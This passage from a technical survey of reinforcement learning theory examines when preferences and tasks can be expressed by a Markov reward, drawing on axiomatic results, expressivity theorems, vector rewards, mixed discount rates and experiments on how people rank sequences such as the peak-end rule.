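If someone's preferences satisfy the axioms, a designer can recover the reward from a modest number of comparisons. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that ranks each step taken once and each step taken twice, then finds the break-even probabilities by binary search. Since $u(t \cdot t) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,r(t)$, the resulting utilities determine $\gamma(t)$ unless $r(t)$ is 0, in which case the designer has to try a different second step. The work grows roughly as $n \log n$, where $n$ is the number of possible steps, rather than with the number of histories.

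### The fifth axiom in the two-action task

The two-action task has a trajectory utility and therefore satisfies the first four axioms. To test the fifth, let $d = u(b) - u(a)$ be the utility of $b$ minus that of $a$ as one-step histories. The task leaves $d$ open, since all its episodes have two steps. Putting $a$ in front of both gives $u(ab) - u(aa) = 1$, and putting $b$ in front gives $u(bb) - u(ba) = -1$. The axiom therefore requires

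$$1 = \gamma(a)\,d \qquad \text{and} \qquad -1 = \gamma(b)\,d.$$

With non-negative discounts, the left equation holds only if $d$ is positive and the right one only if $d$ is negative, so no Markov reward over these steps can represent the task. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of a two-state version of the task to the same axiom.

Discounts above 1 do not help. Adding the step number to each step does not help either, because $d$ then compares $b$ with $a$ at step 2 and both equations stay the same. A negative multiplier would fit the numbers, but a first $b$ would then reverse the agent's preference over second actions, so the agent would still have to remember its first action. For example, with $r(a) = 0$, $r(b) = 1$, $\gamma(a) = 1$ and $\gamma(b) = -1$, the recursion gives 0 to $aa$ and $bb$ and 1 to $ab$ and $ba$.

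Recording the first action in the state does work. The second step is then "$a$ after $a$", "$b$ after $a$", "$a$ after $b$" or "$b$ after $b$", with rewards 0, 1, 1 and 0 respectively. The axiom now has to hold only for sequences that can occur, since "$b$ after $b$" cannot follow a first action of $a$. Bowling and colleagues suggest restricting their axiom in this way for states that carry a finite memory.

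### Earlier theorems and reward multipliers

The theorem builds on two earlier ones, which allow a step to increase or reduce the weight of the future. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) begins with an agent that walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down to a lower path but cannot climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50, and Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes with jumps. No three-state MDP with a fixed discount reproduces all seven values. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the rewards that fit the low path and the four routes with jumps give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, reversing their order.

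Pitis defines preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy. He avoids trajectories because they leave out the risks that an agent ran. A climber's safe descent, for example, does not show what she would have done if the rope had slipped. To the axioms of expected utility he adds three more and an assumption:

- If two policies generate identical processes from a state, the agent is indifferent between them.
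- The ranking of two plans that begin with the same action agrees with their ranking just after that action (dynamic consistency).
- Following policy $\Pi$ for $n$ steps and another policy afterwards approaches the value of following $\Pi$ forever as $n$ grows (horizon continuity).
- Preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or the earlier history.

From these he derives

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s',\Pi)\big],$$

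where $a\Pi$ means taking $a$ and then following $\Pi$. The multiplier $\Gamma(s,a)$ is positive and can exceed 1 for some actions, as long as the distant future eventually loses its weight. Earlier work in economics by Meyer and Epstein capped it at 1, because utilities would grow without limit if a step with a larger multiplier could repeat forever. Pitis replies that such repetition may be impossible. In chess, nobody can make the same opening pawn move again and again.

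Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a similar formula from one extra axiom, with finite trajectories in place of prospects. Their axiom is memorylessness: if $L$ and $M$ are lotteries over futures from the state where trajectory $\tau$ ends, then $\tau \cdot L \succeq \tau \cdot M$ exactly when $L \succeq M$. So $u(t \cdot L)$ and $u(L)$ rank all futures alike. Two expected utilities with the same ranking can differ only in zero point and unit, which gives

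$$u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

A task then needs two numbers per step, a reward and a reward multiplier $m(t)$. Since the multiplier is positive, the past never changes which future is better, and a memoryless policy is optimal whenever every policy has a well-defined value.

Multipliers can still make two poor halves worth more than two good ones. Suppose a good first half is worth 1 and has multiplier 0.1, while a poor first half is worth 0 and has multiplier 1. A good second half is worth 10 and a poor one 9. Two good halves are then worth $1 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2$, and two poor halves are worth 9. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh rule this out with a stronger axiom, additivity, which sets every multiplier to 1 and gives a sum of rewards. They warn that methods that infer a reward from someone's behavior may work poorly if that person's preferences are not additive.

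| Theorem | Object of preference | Main added condition | Multiplier on the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitis | State and policy | Dynamic consistency | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Trajectories | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Trajectories | Additivity | Always 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Histories | Temporal γ-indifference | Between 0 and 1 |

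Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ can be any non-negative number, and to additivity if it is always 1. The equivalence with memorylessness needs an exception for $\gamma(t) = 0$, because such a step makes the agent indifferent between all later events, including ones it would otherwise rank. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds the exception into the axiom by treating these steps as terminal.

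A fixed discount can still produce the right optimal policy. For any $\gamma < 1$, Pitis sets $R(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')]$, where $U^*$ is the utility under the optimal policy. The resulting MDP has the same optimal policy and optimal values, but constructing this reward requires already knowing $U^*$. The MDP may also rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order, as in the cliff example, which matters because a learner spends most of its time choosing among suboptimal policies.

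### Incomparable goods and cyclic choices

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues want the field to entirely abandon modeling environments rather than agents and treating learning as a search for a final solution. They criticize the reward hypothesis less strongly, asking researchers to know what the five axioms exclude and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

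Their main example is completeness. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, they suggest that happiness and justice may have no common measure, and that the same may be true of a walk on the beach and breakfast. Allowing ties does not solve the problem. If you were exactly indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, you would prefer a slightly better breakfast to the walk. If you still have no preference, the two are incomparable rather than equal.

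Bowling and colleagues point to the economist Robert Aumann's 1962 version of utility theory, which does not require completeness. A designer who wants a single reward can also choose a ranking wherever a preference is missing, since the agent has to do something. The reward then includes judgments that nobody held, and the agent will act on them just as it acts on the rest.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept the theorem but argue that living things do not fit its axioms. They point out that evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and argue that there is no fact about which is better. They conclude that an organism's ultimate goal, to persist and reproduce, has no complete ordering and therefore no scalar reward. This doesn't follow, because a pass-or-fail test of survival is a complete ranking with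 two grades, in which grass and grasshoppers tie. Their example counts against completeness only if the goal also includes comparing the survivors.

Cyclic choices violate transitivity. People sometimes choose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, and a majority vote can do the same even if every voter has transitive preferences. No utility can represent a cycle, because it would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, so even a reward with unlimited memory cannot express one.

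Bowling and colleagues reply that a coherent goal cannot be cyclic and that people's behavior is distinct from their goals. The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, in which someone with such preferences would pay a little for each swap around the cycle and end up with the original item and less money. This gives one person a good reason to revise her preferences, but it is less helpful to a developer who must train a system on the votes of many people, since no single person holds the cyclic preference.

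### Allais choices, safety budgets and entropy bonuses

Independence has the longest record of apparent counterexamples. Abel and colleagues cite the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, people make two choices:

| Choice | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | \$1 million for certain | 10% chance of \$5 million, 89% chance of \$1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
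| Second | 11% chance of \$1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of \$5 million, otherwise nothing |

Many people take option 1 in the first choice and option 2 in the second. Within each choice, the options share an 89% chance of the same result, which is \$1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. The remaining 11% of each option is the same in both choices, so independence requires choosing the same option both times. With $u(0) = 0$, preferring option 1 in the first choice implies $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$, and preferring option 2 in the second implies the reverse.

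Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that a coin flip has already determined whether the shared result occurs, but nobody has looked. If it occurs, the choice makes no difference, and if it doesn't, the person faces the same remaining gamble in both cases. A defender of the Allais choices can answer that getting nothing is worse after turning down a certain million. Counting that regret as part of the outcome saves the axiom, but the utility then depends on what was offered earlier.

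Safety budgets also violate independence. Suppose a delivery robot should deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its chance of an accident at or below 1%. Plan $A$ delivers 5 parcels with no risk, and plan $B$ delivers 10 with a 2% risk. $A$ is better because $B$ exceeds the budget. But the preference reverses if each plan is mixed equally with staying in the depot. The mixture with $B$ delivers 5 parcels on average with a 1% risk, which is within the budget, and the mixture with $A$ delivers only 2.5.

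Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals have goals of this kind, since an animal must gather food while keeping its risk of death within limits. This is a better argument than the one about grasshoppers, because such goals do violate the axiom. Bowling and colleagues object that these goals also violate a weaker condition, sequential consistency, which requires the ranking of continuations after a history to stay the same once that history is certain. If the coin selects plan $B$, the robot sets out with a 2% risk that it would have rejected without the toss. It accepts that risk because of an alternative that did not happen, which is harder to defend than the Allais choices. Accepting the risk makes more sense for the owner of a thousand robots, who cares about the fleet's accident rate.

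Entropy bonuses, which many algorithms use to reward randomness in a policy, are also disputed. The soft Bellman equation, which soft Q-learning solves, includes such a bonus. With inverse temperature $\beta = 1$, a state with three actions worth 0 each has a soft value of $\log 3$, about 1.1. A fixed lottery over the same three actions is worth 0, but under the independence axiom the two values should be equal.

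Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The bonus is then the value of being able to choose. He adds axioms for choice, including one that requires the relative probability of two actions to depend only on the difference between their values, regardless of which other actions are available. He proves that, with at least three actions, these axioms imply exactly the soft Bellman equation and its usual stochastic policy.

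Much of the proof depends on a further assumption, that an action's probability determines how much value the agent loses if that action is removed. Pitis calls this assumption strong and accepts that the axioms suit independent actions better than redundant ones. In the example, adding an exact copy of one action raises the state's value from 1.1 to 1.4, although the agent can do nothing new. The result also does not address the Allais choices, because they are between lotteries of pure chance and he still applies independence to such lotteries.

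### Outcomes that no probability can offset

Continuity fails if some outcome is so bad that no benefit could justify any chance of it. Shakerinava and colleagues call this condition "Safety First". Suppose $p$ and $q$ are lotteries with no chance of this catastrophe, and $p$ is better than $q$. A mixture of $p$ and the catastrophe is worse than $q$ if the catastrophe has any chance of happening, and better than $q$ if it has none, so no mixture is exactly as good as $q$.

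Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that if the continuity axiom is dropped and the other three expected utility axioms are kept, a preference can be represented by a list of numbers instead of a single utility. Options are compared by the first number, and by the next only if there is an exact tie. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events, using vectors as rewards and matrices as multipliers. In their example, an agent gives up a high reward to reduce its chance of an unsafe event, and pursues reward only when its options are equally safe.

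People rarely behave as if such outcomes existed. Most will cross a busy road to buy coffee, accepting a tiny risk of death for a small pleasure. Under a strict safety-first rule, the delivery robot would never leave the depot if staying there were even slightly safer. A large finite penalty avoids this and preserves continuity. If safe outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1 and the catastrophe has utility −1,000,000, the safer option is preferred whenever the risks differ by more than one in a million. For smaller differences, the other benefits can decide the choice.

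### Value in the order of events

Temporal γ-indifference excludes goals in which earlier events change which future is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh contrast chess, where only the final position matters, with gymnastics and figure skating, where judges score the whole routine. The reward can still be Markov if the score adds up points for separate jumps, but not if a jump earns points only the first time.

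Preferences may also depend on the order of rewards. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) describes choices between sequences of rewards and keeps completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. It adds an axiom that when a sequence is extended by one reward, the value of the new sequence lies between the value of the old sequence and that of the added reward. Adding a small reward after a large one can therefore lower the total value, whereas with a Markov reward, adding a step with a positive reward never lowers it.

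The standard reply is to put the relevant past into the state. Pitis gives a general method, which treats two histories as the same state if they end in the same environment state and lead to the same preferences over future policies. In the two-action task, this separates the history $a$ from the history $b$. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) states its axioms for preferences over pairs of a history summary and a plan, and its version of dynamic consistency updates the summary after every event. Putting the past into the state is hard in practice because Pitis's method may produce infinitely many states and assumes that someone already knows the preferences.

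State augmentation also can't repair a violation of independence. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximizes its average return minus a penalty for variance. The agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If the penalty is large enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and suggest a larger state. A reward with memory produces this behavior but does not reproduce the preference relation. If the penalty is three times the variance, the agent prefers a guaranteed return of 2 to a guaranteed return of 1. But when each is mixed equally with another guaranteed return of 1, the scores become 0.75 and 1, so the preference reverses. No amount of memory can remove that reversal, because recording more of the past doesn't change either lottery.

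## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The axioms determine when a Markov reward exists, but checking them against a complete set of preferences is hard. A designer usually has one environment and one task, and wants to know whether any Markov reward expresses that task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward expresses some tasks, and gave an algorithm that finds one whenever one exists. The states, actions, transitions and discount factor are fixed, and the designer chooses only the reward.

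### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues let the designer state a task in three forms:

- A set of acceptable policies. All of them must have the same value from the starting state, and every other policy must have a lower value. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value, as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- An ordering of policies, which may leave some pairs uncompared.
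- An ordering of trajectories of a fixed length. For example, reaching the goal within thirty steps may rank above reaching only a halfway point.

The policies here are deterministic and memoryless. A Markov reward can make any one of them optimal by giving 1 for that policy's action in each state and 0 for any other action. Difficulties arise when a task also places requirements on other policies.

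### Unreachable states and exclusive-or tasks

Suppose the agent starts in state $s_0$ and can never reach $s_1$. The designer accepts only the policy that takes $a_2$ in $s_0$ and $a_1$ in $s_1$. A policy that takes $a_2$ in both states behaves identically, so the two have the same value under every reward. No reward can therefore single out the accepted policy, but this is fairly harmless because the designer could never observe the difference.

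Exclusive-or tasks are more serious. Let the agent alternate between $s_0$ and $s_1$ whatever it does, and write $\pi_{ij}$ for the policy that takes $a_i$ in $s_0$ and $a_j$ in $s_1$. The designer accepts $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, which use each action in exactly one state. This is the two-action task again, except that the state now shows which step it is and the episode never ends. The value of a policy is the sum of what it earns in $s_0$ and what it earns in $s_1$, so

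$$V(\pi_{12}) + V(\pi_{21}) = V(\pi_{11}) + V(\pi_{22}).$$

If both acceptable policies beat both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. Therefore, no Markov reward can express the task, even in the looser version. Any reward that makes $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ both optimal also makes the other two policies optimal.

Abel and colleagues also give an argument that covers other transitions. The policy improvement theorem implies that an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering the policy's value. If the agent starts from an acceptable policy, every policy along the way must also be acceptable. Any two acceptable policies must therefore be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in a single state. A chain between $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ has to pass through $\pi_{11}$ or $\pi_{22}$.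 The same argument rules out a Markov reward for the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, since moving left everywhere and moving up everywhere differ in every square.

A connected set can still fail the strict version. If the designer accepts every policy except $\pi_{22}$, the equation above gives $\pi_{22}$ the same value as the other three whenever those three have equal values. A higher reward for $a_1$ than for $a_2$ in both states satisfies the looser version.

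*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) overstates the result by applying it to any finite environment. If an environment has only one state, any set of acceptable policies can be expressed by a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest. Abel and colleagues claim only that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

### Finding a reward by linear programming

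The algorithm relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ be the policy's discounted number of visits to each state-action pair, called its occupancy. Then

$$V_\pi(s_0) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a) = R \cdot \rho_\pi.$$

The environment determines the occupancies, so only the rewards are unknown. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm computes the occupancy of each acceptable policy and of each policy on the "fringe", meaning the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one state. It then solves a linear program:

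$$\max_{R,\,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad R\cdot\rho_g = R\cdot\rho_{g'}, \qquad R\cdot\rho_f + \varepsilon \le R\cdot\rho_g,$$

for all acceptable policies $g$ and $g'$ and all fringe policies $f$. Multiplying the rewards by a constant also multiplies $\varepsilon$, so a practical version limits their size. If the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive, the solution $R$ expresses the task. If it is 0, no Markov reward does.

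In the exclusive-or task with $\gamma = 0.9$, every policy has about 5.26 discounted visits to $s_0$ and 4.74 to $s_1$. Taking $a_1$ instead of $a_2$ in $s_0$ gains $D = 5.26\,[R(s_0,a_1) - R(s_0,a_2)]$. For $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ to have equal values, taking $a_1$ instead of $a_2$ in $s_1$ must also gain $D$. Beating $\pi_{22}$ by a margin $\varepsilon$ then requires $\varepsilon \le D$, and beating $\pi_{11}$ by the same margin requires $\varepsilon \le -D$. The largest possible $\varepsilon$ is 0, so the algorithm reports that no Markov reward expresses the task.

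Comparing against the fringe is enough because any path of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the optimum has to cross it. This saves a lot of work. Four states and three actions allow 81 policies, but a single acceptable policy has only eight neighbors. (The bound that Abel and colleagues give on the size of the fringe omits the number of states, but the correct count is still polynomial.)

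For an ordering of policies or trajectories, the program has one constraint per comparison. The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description, but that description can be enormous. With 20 states and three actions, a complete ordering covers about 3.5 billion policies. The method also works only if rewards can be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues prove that if every reward must be 0 or 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

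### Testing random tasks

Abel and colleagues ran this algorithm on small random environments, using 200 randomly drawn sets of acceptable policies per data point. Unless they were varying one of these settings, each environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. In nearly all conditions, some tasks had no Markov reward that could express them. More tasks passed the looser test than the strict one. The share of tasks that a Markov reward could express fell as the sets grew larger and as the acceptable policies became less alike.

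These results show that the failures extend beyond a few contrived examples, but they don't measure how often Markov rewards fail to express real tasks. If two of the 81 policies are drawn at random, they differ in more than one state 90% of the time, and the chain argument rules out all such pairs. But designers rarely want two unrelated policies and nothing in between. Abel and colleagues also caution that the trends may depend on the environments they chose.

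They also tested whether a learner can learn from the rewards the program finds. On a 4-by-3 grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways, they specified two policies that are very cautious near the fire. Q-learning with the computed reward quickly found one of them. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it fell slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward favors somewhat different behavior.

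### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) treats a task as a ranking of all policies, including stochastic ones, and gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express each of three kinds of task.

When there are several objectives, each objective has its own Markov reward $R_i$ and expected return $J_i$. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on these returns if and only if some weighted sum $\sum_i w_i R_i$ does. For example, suppose a robot serves one of two people at each step. Always serving the first gives them expected returns of 10 and 0, always serving the second gives 0 and 10, and flipping a coin at each step gives 5 and 5. If we judge a policy by the worse-off person's expected return, the coin flip scores 5 and the other two policies score 0. But any weighted sum places the coin flip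 halfway between the other two policies, so it can't rank the coin flip above both. A single Markov reward also can't express strict priorities among objectives, or the goal of maximizing one return while keeping another above a minimum, except in degenerate cases such as two objectives that always agree.

Someone averse to risk might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. A curved function of the return, such as its square root, can capture this preference, since $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ is greater than $\tfrac12\sqrt{11} \approx 1.66$. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards have the same discount factor of at least 0.5 and rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. Therefore, no Markov reward with the same discount factor can produce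 a return equal to the square root of another's, unless the original return is constant. With a square root, an extra unit is worth less to an agent that has already collected a lot, so the reward for a step depends on the total so far.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the discount factor to be at least 0.5. Some condition of this kind is necessary. With one state, three actions and $\gamma = 0.1$, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 rank all trajectories exactly as rewards of 0, 1 and 3 do, because the first step where two trajectories' rewards differ determines which return is higher. But the two returns are not related by a linear formula. The theorem also covers trajectories that a given environment could never produce. If only one route leads to each state, the state determines the past, and a Markov reward can produce any transformation.

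An example of a modal task is "you should always be able to return to the start", which means the agent must keep a way back but need not use it. In a known environment, a designer can list the states with no way back and penalize entering them, but the list changes if someone adds a one-way door. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal task has a suitable Markov reward in each particular environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the task's ranking does not depend on the transitions. They consider the first result of little help because reinforcement learning is meant for environments the designer does not fully know.

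Abel and colleagues found a similar problem with ordinary tasks. Suppose $a_1$ keeps the agent in place and $a_2$ moves it in one environment, the effects are swapped in another, and we want the same policies to be optimal in both. A reward that depends only on the state can achieve this in either environment alone, but no single state-only reward works in both. A reward that may also depend on the action can.

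### Reward machines, temporal logic and other formalisms

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. It counts one as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ranking of stationary memoryless policies that the second can. The table shows five of the 17.

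| Formalism | Score of a policy | A ranking it cannot produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | The exclusive-or ranking |
| Reward machine | The same, with rewards from an automaton that reads the history | All policies that eventually reach a goal tie, above those that never do |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the trajectory is true | Three deterministic policies in strict order in a deterministic environment |
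| Limit average | Long-run average reward per step | One policy beats another only because of its early steps |
| Trajectory utility | Expected utility of the whole trajectory | A 50% chance of a certain trajectory is enough, and a higher chance is no better |

A reward machine can express the exclusive-or ranking by remembering the previous action, but it can't express every objective that temporal logic can. An agent that waits at a door and leaves with probability $p$ at each step is certain to leave eventually if $p$ is positive, and never leaves if $p = 0$. The temporal logic formula "eventually the agent leaves" therefore scores 1 for every positive $p$ and 0 for $p = 0$. A discounted sum of rewards changes continuously with $p$, so if all positive values of $p$ tie, $p = 0$ must tie with them. Temporal logic can't express every ranking either, because a formula is either true or false.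 In a deterministic environment, every deterministic policy scores 0 or 1, so at least two of any three policies tie.

Reward machines, temporal logic and limit averages can each express rankings that the other two cannot, so no single replacement for Markov rewards is best for every task. Arbitrary rankings of policies are among the most expressive formalisms in the comparison, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize them efficiently in general. They do not analyze this trade-off between expressiveness and efficient optimization, and they leave out policies with memory, which many history-dependent tasks need.

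Some of the equivalence proofs also rely on very permissive definitions. For example, any trajectory utility is a function of an ordinary discounted return. The proof chooses rewards that give every trajectory a different return, then converts each return into the desired utility with an arbitrary function that would be useless to a learning algorithm.

### Vector rewards

In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) replaces the single reward with a vector and calls a policy acceptable if its expected return in every dimension reaches a minimum. This works for the exclusive-or task, for example when $a_1$ earns $(0,0)$, $a_2$ earns $(1,-1)$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and the minimums are 2 and −8.

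| Policy | Expected returns | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{11}$ | 0, 0 | No, the first is too low |
| $\pi_{12}$ | 4.74, −4.74 | Yes |
| $\pi_{21}$ | 5.26, −5.26 | Yes |
| $\pi_{22}$ | 10, −10 | No, the second is too low |

Together, the two minimums require the discounted number of $a_2$ actions to lie between 2 and 8. A single reward with one minimum can exclude policies that use $a_2$ too rarely or policies that use it too often, but not both.

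In Miura's general condition, each policy's occupancy is a point in space. A vector reward can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones if and only if no unacceptable point is a weighted average of acceptable points. A one-dimensional reward is enough if and only if no weighted average of acceptable points equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones. In the exclusive-or task, the midpoint between $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$ is also the midpoint between $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$, so a one-dimensional reward is not enough.

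The occupancy of a deterministic policy is never a weighted average of other policies' occupancies. Vector rewards can therefore express any set of acceptable deterministic policies, provided no unacceptable policy has the same occupancy as an acceptable one. The proof may use one reward dimension per unacceptable policy, which quickly becomes impractical.

A random policy that flips a fair coin in each state still passes both tests, with returns of 5 and −5, although it repeats its previous action half the time. No vector reward could exclude it while accepting $\pi_{12}$ and $\pi_{21}$, because its occupancy is the midpoint of theirs.

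### Objectives with different discount rates

A preference is time-consistent if a plan that is best now is still best when it is time to carry out its later steps. An agent with a single fixed discount factor has time-consistent preferences, but combining the objectives of two such agents can produce preferences that are not time-consistent.

Suppose an agent has two equally weighted objectives, which have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and value each unit of reward equally. It can choose between 1 unit at some time and 1.25 units one step later.

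| When the agent compares them | 1 unit sooner | 1.25 units later |
|---|---|---|
| At the time of the sooner option | $1 + 1 = 2$ | $1.25\,(0.5 + 0.9) = 1.75$ |
| Ten steps before | $0.5^{10} + 0.9^{10} \approx 0.350$ | $1.25\,(0.5^{11} + 0.9^{11}) \approx 0.393$ |

Ten steps ahead, the agent plans to wait for the larger amount, but when the time comes it takes the smaller, sooner one. The objective with the steeper discount always ranks the sooner amount higher, while the other always ranks the later amount higher. But the steeper discount gives very little weight to rewards ten steps away, so the other objective determines the plan.

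Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how much value an agent can lose this way. An agent chooses between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working forever is worth 3.00, but playing today and working forever after is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again. If it keeps replanning, it plays forever, which is worth only 1.00.

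Pitis proves that this problem has no general Markov solution. He assumes that each objective and the combined preference satisfy the expected utility axioms and time consistency, and that the combined preference is indifferent whenever every objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant. Now compare two futures after the same action. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences in their value to the two objectives once the action is over. Before the action, the objectives discount these differences by $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, while time consistency requires a single factor $\gamma_\Sigma$ for the combined preference:

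$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2 = \gamma_\Sigma\,(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2).$$

If the two futures have equal value under the first objective but not under the second, then $\Delta_1 = 0$ and $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_2$. If they have equal value under the second but not under the first, then $\gamma_\Sigma = \gamma_1$. The same $\gamma_\Sigma$ can satisfy both cases only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2$.

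The solution is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working as planned. The agent only has to store one extra number per objective. These numbers depend only on elapsed time if the discount factors are constant, but on the states visited and actions taken if the discount factors vary with them.

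The method has two drawbacks. It does not determine the combined discount factor, which Pitis considers an ethical question rather than a technical one. It also lets the agent's first preferences govern all later ones. In the example with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, the patient objective has about 357 times the weight of the impatient one after ten steps. If the objectives belong to different people, the impatient person may not accept this weighting.

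Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which gradually mixes the present weights back in. In his test, the agent's preferences shift over ten steps from constant play toward occasional play. An agent that keeps its original plan gets a value of 3.200, judged by its first preferences, but never adapts. An agent that always follows its present preferences gets 2.635. With 95% of the old weights carried over at each step, the agent plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every ten steps, for a value of 3.163.

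People often show the same reversal. Many would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow, but prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30. Economists often describe this with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward after a delay $t$ by $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$. A mixture of fixed discount rates behaves similarly. In the earlier example, the combined weight falls by 30% over the first step but by only about 10% between steps ten and eleven. If the rates in the mixture follow an exponential distribution, the average weight is exactly hyperbolic. A single hyperbolic objective would lead to the same choices, so this similarity does not prove that people procrastinate because they have several objectives.

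### Whether a better state solves the problem

Several of these failures are due to a poor choice of state rather than to the reward. Adding the previous action to the state solves the exclusive-or task over trajectories, adding a running total handles the square root of the return, and adding Pitis's weights handles different discount rates. A reward machine keeps enough memory to make a reward Markov again, so standard algorithms apply, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) notes.

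How much memory the agent needs depends on what it has to remember. With rewards of 0 or 1 and no discounting, the total after 20 steps has only 21 possible values. With a discount factor of 0.99, every sequence of rewards has a different total, so there are $2^{20}$ possible values, or about a million. The designer can round the totals, but then the reward is only approximate. The designer also has to know in advance what to record, and for modal tasks this means knowing the environment.

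Changing the state also changes the task, which is partly why Abel and colleagues keep the state fixed. For example, an agent that remembers its previous action has more policies available, and the original task does not specify which of the new ones are acceptable.

A Markov reward cannot express some tasks even if the state records the whole history. Adding memory does not help with a preference about an unreachable state, because that state never occurs. It also does not help with tasks that set a target for a probability or compare several expected returns. Subramani and colleagues prove that even a utility function over complete trajectories cannot express "a 50% chance is enough". If one trajectory has a higher utility than the alternative, raising its probability always raises the expected utility, even when that probability is already above 50%. To express such a task, the designer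 has to change how the agent scores a policy, for example by setting a minimum for an expected return, as Miura does.

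## How people and AI judges rank whole sequences

Developers often learn a reward from judgments instead of writing it by hand. They show a person or an AI system two pieces of behavior, ask which is better, and fit a reward to the answers. The usual fitting method assumes the judge values each step and adds up the values. Experiments on memory for pain give one reason to doubt this, and studies of cyclic choices raise a separate problem.

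### The peak-end rule

If every moment of pain has a negative reward, adding pain to the end of an episode must lower the total reward, with or without discounting. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people's choices follow this rule in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*. In a short trial, 32 male students each held one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to about 15 °C, which most still found unpleasant. Seven minutes after the second trial, they had to choose which trial to repeat. Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long one, even though the short one would have minimized their total pain.

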